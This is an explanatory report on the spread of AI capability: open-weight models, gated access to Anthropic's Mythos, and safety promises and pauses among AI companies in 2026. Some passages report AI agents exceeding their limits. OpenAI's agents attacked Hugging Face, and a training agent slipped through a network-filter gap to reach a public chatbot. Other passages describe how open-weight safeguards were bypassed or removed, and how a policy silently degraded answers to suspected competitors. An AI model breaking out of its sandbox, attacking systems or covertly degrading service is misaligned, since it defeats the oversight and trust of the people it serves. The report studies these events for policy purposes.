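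AI development meets these conditions less well than a village fishery does. Rivals can't easily see how carefully a company tests its models, so promises among AI companies are harder to check than a catch of fish. Graduated penalties work when early offences do limited damage, but a single release of a sufficiently dangerous model could be catastrophic. Most people affected by AI have no say in the rules developers set for themselves. Open-weight models also make it hard to define who belongs to the group.

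The members of such a group may also be very unequal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a simulation in which one agent has the right to take everything left in the shared pool, and notes that earlier simulations never included this. An AI company with a large enough lead might be in a similar position. It would have less reason to fear penalties from the other companies, and they would have less reason to hold back while waiting to see what it did.

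## Open-weight models and the spread of AI capability since 2023

Whether one AI company can build a large lead depends partly on how quickly others can copy what it has done. Since 2023, they have often done so within a year. Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, and some developers publish open-weight models, which others can use without paying to train their own.

### Why cheaper training helps the leaders too

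Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling costs affect the distribution of AI. The computing power per dollar of machine learning chips has doubled about every two years. Better algorithms have also halved the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard every nine months. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training such a classifier about thirteenfold in two years. Training one to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

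Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of these savings. Through the access effect, more people can afford a model of a given standard. Through the performance effect, the same budget buys a better model, which helps everyone, including the companies with the largest budgets.

Suppose training a model with some new ability costs $1 billion today, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. Suppose also that three companies can spend $1 billion on a model, another 30 can spend $100 million, and another 300 can spend $10 million, and that these budgets stay fixed.

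| | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a model with the ability | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| Companies that can afford it | 3 | 33 | 333 |
| Training that $1 billion buys, at today's prices | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

After four years, 111 times as many companies have the ability, but each of the three leaders can train a model that would cost $100 billion today. The leaders still have ten times the budget of the next group, so the other companies have become much more capable without catching up. In practice, the leaders have also increased their spending, which can widen the gap.

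How much the gap matters depends on the task. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a company with a bigger budget can now improve very little on that, and small developers can match it. In a lawsuit, though, a slightly better model may be enough to win. Someone who wants to cause harm may need only a fixed level of ability, however far ahead the leaders are. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

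The paper's model assumes that companies can use only the AI systems they train themselves. Open-weight models break this assumption. If one of the three leaders in the example publishes its model's weights today, the other 330 companies and anyone else with enough hardware can run it without waiting for costs to fall. A few developers' decisions about what to publish can then affect the spread of capabilities more than the falling price of computing does.

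### From Llama to the Chinese models of 2026

Meta offered its Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights about a week later. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including most businesses. Closed models, which people can use only through servers the developer controls, were still far better.

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leaders in January 2025 with R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say they think few people did valuable work with R1, but that two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Chinese models now also dominate the usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter,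 two services through which people get models, according to a US congressional advisory body cited by The News.

American developers have become more cautious about releasing the weights of their best models. OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, but two days later it released GPT-5, a much more capable closed model. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is also closed, according to Epoch AI's list of models.

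Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail by taking the best one available each day and counting back to the last date when no model was significantly better. The average lag was four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. It rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with.

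Open-weight models are probably further behind than public tests suggest. They tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The leading companies also don't release all their best models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind in hacking and other cyber skills. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the cyber gap at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, but it used different tests and an earlier GLM model, so the two figures don't show that the gap is growing.

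A model that is free to download may still be too large to run at home. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). But smaller models catch up quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. Paying someone else to run a large open-weight model can also be very cheap. AISI calculated that, on cyber tasks both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

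### American companies and Chinese models

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairs had spent seven months looking at three companies. Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. DoorDash, a food delivery company, checks its software with an American frontier model for the harder work and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for the easier work, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*.

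The chairs accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought for similar reasons. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or the Chinese government does next, and AISI lists this as a benefit of open weights. Dependence is more of a concern for future models. The chairs note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also worry that a model might misbehave in ways ordinary tests miss, and that a business may not know which models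 the products it buys contain.

They also say Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect large numbers of answers from American closed models, then trained their own models on them, a technique known as distillation. If so, keeping weights private only slows the spread of capabilities, because a company that sells access to its model also gives rivals answers to train on.

The chairs make 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists systematic testing of Chinese models, an "AI bill of materials" and an American open-weight initiative. So the chairs object mainly to who makes the models rather than to open weights. An American replacement would remove the dependence on China, but criminals could misuse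 an equally capable model just as easily.

### What publishing weights gains and costs

Open weights let people study a model without the developer's permission. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. AISI says that some of its safety research needs access to weights. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building.

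Open-weight models also weaken developers' control over how AI is used. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a July 2026 essay, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. Users with an open-weight model don't have to rely on the developer to reverse such a policy.

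This protection is weaker at the frontier. DoorDash can refuse to pay high prices for simple work, but it still buys help with its hardest tasks from a company that controls a closed model. Open-weight competitors therefore do more to limit what the leading companies can charge for last year's abilities than to limit their control over the newest ones.

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but the House chairs say that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

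People often don't need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards because they can get around them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while none worked on Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI has no such interest and had a similar experience with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got around this by retrying a few times.

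Publication is also close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse, since one developer can release a dangerous model whatever the others decide.

### The adaptation buffer

Even people who accept this objection may doubt that anyone can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues that governments should instead use the time before these capabilities spread, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee that AI will have a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available.

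Toner's argument depends on the difference between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. At any given time, only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, and doing so takes enormous numbers of chips, which a government can track. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed capability, so the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. In the example above, a government that wanted to control it would have to supervise three companies today and 333 in four years.

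She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land has enough in the soil to build one. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that nuclear non-proliferation was somewhat enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium. Enforcing it still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

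The buffer grows if developers delay the wide release of a capability or researchers learn to predict it earlier. If open-weight models trail the leading models by six months, and researchers can foresee a capability six months before any model has it, defenders have a year to prepare. Toner suggests spending that time on measures such as helping operators of power and water systems improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

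Some of these preparations take much longer than a year. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A published software fix can also help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Defenders therefore have to deliver repairs quickly as well as find the flaws.

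Toner admits that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, since it has no experience with such systems.

### Beyond the leading companies

Rules for a few leading companies can't be enough if dangerous capabilities eventually reach everyone. A 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND argues that such rules already miss much of the risk, because millions of models, agents and applications are spreading faster than any government can track. In this view, AI matters largely because machines are fast, cheap to copy and never forget, so even mediocre models are powerful in large numbers. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk have the gap RAND describes, because they don't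 cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web.

The RAND paper goes further and says that this ecosystem is already a "distributed superintelligence", because models and agents working together can do things that no single model can. The same is true of people working together in a large organization, so this is weak grounds for the label, and the case for wider rules doesn't depend on it.

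Governments also still have reason to pay attention to the largest developers. Pilz and colleagues expect these developers to discover most dangerous abilities first, so the rest of society learns from their tests what to prepare for. The open-weight models closest to the frontier also come from a small number of companies. A government could supervise those companies much more easily than the millions of people who use their models, but most of these companies are in China, outside the American government's authority.

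Konwinski worries about the opposite problem, that too few people can work at the frontier. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so scientists who want to study the most advanced systems usually have to join one of a handful of secretive companies. He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and independent scientists would share frontier-scale computing and access to the best models. Governments and philanthropists would help pay for it. He argues that this would make AI safer, just as medicine and aviation improved when people could openly look for mistakes.

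Konwinski doesn't want openness regardless of the consequences, and he concedes that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies. He hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards ideas that those companies overlook. He cites the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it. But publishing a protocol costs little and gives nobody the means to build a weapon. A commons that trained a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would have to decide whether to publish it, and he doesn't propose a rule for deciding.

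The commons seems more useful for spreading information than for spreading models. Independent scientists with access to the best systems could tell the public what those systems can do, even if nobody published the weights.

### Evidence of harm and benefit

The clearest reported harm so far occurred in South Korea in the autumn of 2026. Hackers broke into at least seven financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool that automates much of the work of hacking computer systems. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker ran ARTEX with a DeepSeek model.

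The Korean bank hacks are good evidence that AI now helps criminals, but weaker evidence against open weights. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) reports that ARTEX can also connect to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that nobody had identified the attacker. The damage was limited at first because the hackers got into less secure supporting networks, not the banks' core systems.

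The evidence that open weights bring benefits has a similar weakness. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's claim that it worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. But Z.ai did this before it published GLM-5.3's weights, so a company with a closed model could have done the same. A more direct example is Hugging Face, which used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, though his company's business depends on open models.

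The economic benefits are easier to see, since companies like DoorDash have saved money by switching some work to open-weight models. Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to such a model, but that is only mildly reassuring about the newest ones, such as GLM-5.3, whose weights have been available only since 28 August 2026.

### Is there a norm about releasing weights?

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it let customers use the model but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish safety tests, according to Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026). The company said the model's cyber abilities had grown faster than it expected. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to their knowledge no Chinese developer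 had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

Z.ai's public explanation for the delay is a start, because other developers may now have to explain themselves if they don't wait. But Z.ai gave up little by waiting. It took the visible steps of a careful release but achieved little of their purpose, since Fasano and colleagues could still easily get past the safeguards a month later.

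Other developers' behaviour is also weak evidence about norms. The leading American companies keep their best weights private, which protects their sales as well as the public. Chinese companies publish weights partly to win users abroad. A norm would be easier to recognise if developers followed it even when it went against their interests.

Many researchers criticise companies for closing their models, and security officials criticise companies for opening them. The largest American technology companies were resisting broad limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Without some agreement on what counts as a violation, one company's restraint mostly delays the spread of a capability. Anthropic limited a model with strong hacking abilities to selected defenders in April 2026,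 and about five months later anyone could download one with similar abilities.

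## Claude Mythos and access for selected defenders

Anthropic announced that model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. The company said it had no plans to offer the model to the public, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Releasing a model only to users the developer has selected or verified is called gated access.

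### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. The eleven partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain widely used software also got access. They all used the model through Anthropic or the large cloud companies. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

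The case for starting with these organisations is that one repair can protect very many people. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. When maintainers fix such flaws, the fix protects everyone who installs the update, including people in countries with no partner in the programme.

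On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, across more than 15 countries. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

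### Finding flaws was easier than fixing them

On 22 May, Anthropic said in its first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

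It published more about open-source software, which it scanned itself. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 14 per cent. Repairing one took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the position on 2 November, this time for flaws of every severity and for all Claude models:

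| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers are known to have fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported. The true share could be higher, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it and 3,225 of the reports went out without outside review and may include false alarms. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that some totals fell between October and November after it found that many of its reports were duplicates. However, a repair protects only the users who install it.

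Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repairs for 26,153 findings, a much worse figure of 0.8 per cent. But most of those findings had never reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed about 9 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn.

By any of these measures, people could not check and repair flaws nearly as fast as the models found them. Companies with paid staff were faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product that then used a weaker, publicly available model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster mainly because they were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

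In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic has partly answered this by publishing a hash for each flaw, a code computed from the flaw's details, so that outsiders can later confirm Anthropic hasn't changed its account. But they can't tell whether the flaw is serious until Anthropic releases the details.

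Schneier also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, withholding it gained defenders little time, because attackers already had equally good tools. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they are worse at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting what they find. It cites AISI, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. This is decent evidence that Mythos was better than other models at carrying out attacks, the ability Anthropic most wanted to withhold.

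### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI had started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants prove who they are, and those who provide stronger proof get models that refuse fewer requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who could defend themselves. *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM, suggested that OpenAI's programme might be a more realistic route to access for people in Australia and New Zealand, since no organisation from either country was among Anthropic's first partners.

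*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels that OpenAI's programme had by May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got a version that helped them find flaws, analyse malicious software and check fixes. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, could also help with authorised tests in which defenders attack their own systems. OpenAI gave it only to a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure, so OpenAI too was selecting its users at the top level.

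Verification gives far more people access than a list of partners does, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the model in a given year, or of losing their account to someone who will. The chance of at least one case is about 5 per cent with 50 users and over 99 per cent with 5,000. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because each of Anthropic's 50 partners may have had many employees using the model. But it shows why OpenAI requires extra account security and monitors for misuse in addition to checking identity, which does little to predict what someone will do.

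OpenAI can at least suspend an account when it notices misuse. That makes a few bad users less dangerous than they would be with an open-weight model, if OpenAI notices in time.

### From 50 organisations to the public

Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for only nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards, and offered existing partners an upgrade to the less restricted Mythos 5. A week earlier, it had said that no developer had yet built safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. Fable 5 partly avoided this problem by giving up precision. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that a weaker model answered questions about certain high-risk subjects in cybersecurity or biology, which also blocked some legitimate security work.

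Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. The government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) traces this concern to a report from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

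The government restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the order on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had by then agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models.

Anthropic then looked for ways to share the benefits of Mythos 5 without letting everyone give it instructions. From 21 August, business customers could have the model scan their own code and send back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build the model into their products (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Hospital staff using such a product could receive a repair but could not ask the model to plan an attack. This spreads much of the protection but little of the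 ability to do harm. It also leaves the hospital dependent on Anthropic, which decides what the product may do.

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals on any paid plan have been able to apply for one of three levels of access since 6 October. These levels cover Mythos 5.1 and other recent models, and Project Glasswing's members moved into one of them. Six months after the launch, Anthropic's system had come to closely resemble OpenAI's.

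### Did rivals catch up when Anthropic expected?

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without adequate safeguards. Six months had passed only in December, so it is too early to say whether as many companies will have such models as Anthropic predicted.

The first rivals to Mythos took less time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes GPT-5.5, released in late April, as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. In June the US government, worried about GPT-5.6, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said this sort of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

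Neither of those models was free to download, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was from 28 August, less than three months after Anthropic's prediction. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best models in cyber skills. That would put it at about the level of the best models in March or April, when Anthropic was first testing Mythos Preview with its partners. Its safeguards were also easy to get past. Anthropic was therefore right about the danger but, if anything, expected it to begin later than it did.

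### Who decides which countries can defend themselves?

In the programme's first two months, organisations lobbied Anthropic for access. Axios argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had become a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because they could decide which defenders got the best tools and make money from the decision. A security company without access might lose customers to one that had it. Anthropic seemed to recognise the problem at the launch, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

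Shared software reduced the harm that Anthropic's choice of partners did to excluded countries. An Australian bank that uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's repairs as much as an American one does. Exclusion matters more for software that only one country uses, such as its pension payment system, because partners abroad have little reason to look for flaws in it.

The June expansion left many countries without access. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries, including India, Japan, Australia and several in western Europe. The list is incomplete, but all the countries on it are friendly to the United States and none is in Africa or Latin America. An excluded government could ask Anthropic to reconsider, apply to OpenAI, or wait.

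The American order then showed that even governments on good terms with Anthropic couldn't count on access. It came ten days after the company announced its expansion abroad, and it made no exception for allies. The European Commission urgently assessed the consequences, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the matter with world leaders at a G7 lunch, according to Tech Policy Press. A government may have a better claim than a company to make such decisions for its own citizens, but people in other countries can't vote out either the American government or Anthropic's board.

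An article in The Korea Times (2026) observed that countries used to take access to the best models for granted but now have to ask which ones they can use at all. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, published by Stanford University, predicts that countries will seek guaranteed access to foreign models while developing some capacity of their own, including by modifying open-weight models. Domestic capacity could help a country keep its access to foreign models, since a threat to cut it off is weaker if it has a tolerable substitute.

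Few countries can do this well alone. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers, meaning countries with some international influence but far less than the United States or China, are stronger when they work together. ENISA, an agency that serves 27 countries, could, for example, use one grant of access to examine software that several of them run, and pass the fixes to members too small to have a team of their own. A group of countries could also negotiate with AI companies as one large customer. Neither approach would have prevented the June order, but there is more to lose by cutting off a whole bloc than a single country.

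Access is also of little use to a government that can't act on what the model finds. In *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, an article for Just Security, Jili (2026) considers access to frontier AI together with the capacity of a country's institutions, and the repair figures support this approach. A ministry with Mythos and two security specialists would probably get a very long list of flaws and fix few of them. A ministry with a weaker model and 50 specialists might fix most of what it found. For the countries with the fewest specialists, training people may help more than a place on Anthropic's list.

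### Concentrating a capability first and spreading it later

The defenders' head start lasted a little under five months, if the release of GLM-5.3 marks its end. Project Glasswing was in effect an attempt to lengthen what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, and it gave an advantage to companies such as Mozilla, which could repair their own products quickly. Open-source maintainers gained less, and had fixed only about 200 of the reported flaws by around the time the head start ended. A longer delay would have helped them only if they also had more people to do the repairs, so Anthropic's later $35 million fund for open-source security may matter as much as the original restriction. However, the fund provides credits for using Claude rather than money for salaries.

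In the software industry, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainer privately and waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a repair becomes available. This norm gives the maintainer time to repair the flaw and users time to update. It is most useful when attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw during the wait. Once many people have a model like Mythos, an attacker may find it in the first week, even if every honest researcher keeps quiet. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three industry groups expect attackers using AI to overwhelm many organisations in the near term because they can exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Anthropic advises shortening the time it takes to repair software and install updates, which would make the norm safer to keep.

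Giving defenders a capability first suits software unusually well because a fix, unlike a vaccine, costs almost nothing to copy. It also requires trusting whoever gets access first, since exclusive access to a tool that finds software flaws could help someone plan a coup.

In this case, competition limited how long anyone had to rely on that trust. Anthropic widened access partly because it expected others to have similar models soon. An excluded country could turn to OpenAI within a week and to an open-weight model within five months. A developer two years ahead of everyone else could keep its list of partners short for as long as it or its government wanted.

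## Safety promises among rival AI companies

Anthropic decided by itself how long to restrict Mythos, and no rival had to do the same. Such restraint might last longer if the leading AI companies shared a norm about it. They are few and watch one another closely, which should help. But they compete for the same customers, and each could gain by breaking a promise that the others keep.

### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

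In September 2023, Anthropic published the first scaling policy, a promise to match a company's safeguards to what its models can do. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI announced a similar plan, its Preparedness Framework, for a British summit on AI safety that autumn and published it in December.

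These policies depend on companies deciding in advance which capabilities are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that helps people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. A company could test for this by having novices carry out a simulation of the work, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

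In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Four more joined later. Each company promised that, before a summit in Paris the following February, it would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable and its plan for staying below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk low enough, but the companies chose their own thresholds.

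By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a policy, though xAI's was only a draft. Z.ai was not among the 12. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) described the company's own progress, but no outside body was responsible for checking such accounts.

There is some evidence that companies acted on their thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI said its Astra models might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it kept many research jobs paused until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI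 confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed a model at that level. It still released Astra, but the threshold affected how the company worked on it.

Unwritten promises have been much harder to judge. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made this a firm public commitment, so anyone who thought it had broken its word had no written promise to cite.

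### Exceptions for less careful rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI has to announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its own policy in October 2024.

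Under clauses like these, the least careful company can lead the others to lower their safeguards. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases a model with safeguards rated 4. The first three could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the fourth.

The argument for such clauses is that one company's caution achieves little once someone else sells the same capability. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because a criminal needs only one model, but less so for accidents. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. If four are already taking that risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 34 per cent, and the fifth raises it to 41 per cent. The fifth company adds about 7 percentage points of risk, which is less than the 10 it would add alone but still a lot.

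In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards weren't ready. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. Gan's race model only partly supports his claim. In the model, one company's restraint lowers the risk, but much less than a common pace does.

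Anthropic made a new pledge in June, to slow down if every rival did too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some training for two weeks, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August. The company also introduced a rule that its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In November OpenAI added a central system that cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop it, according to Raj's *Stopped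 in 35 secs* (2026).

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The wider pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

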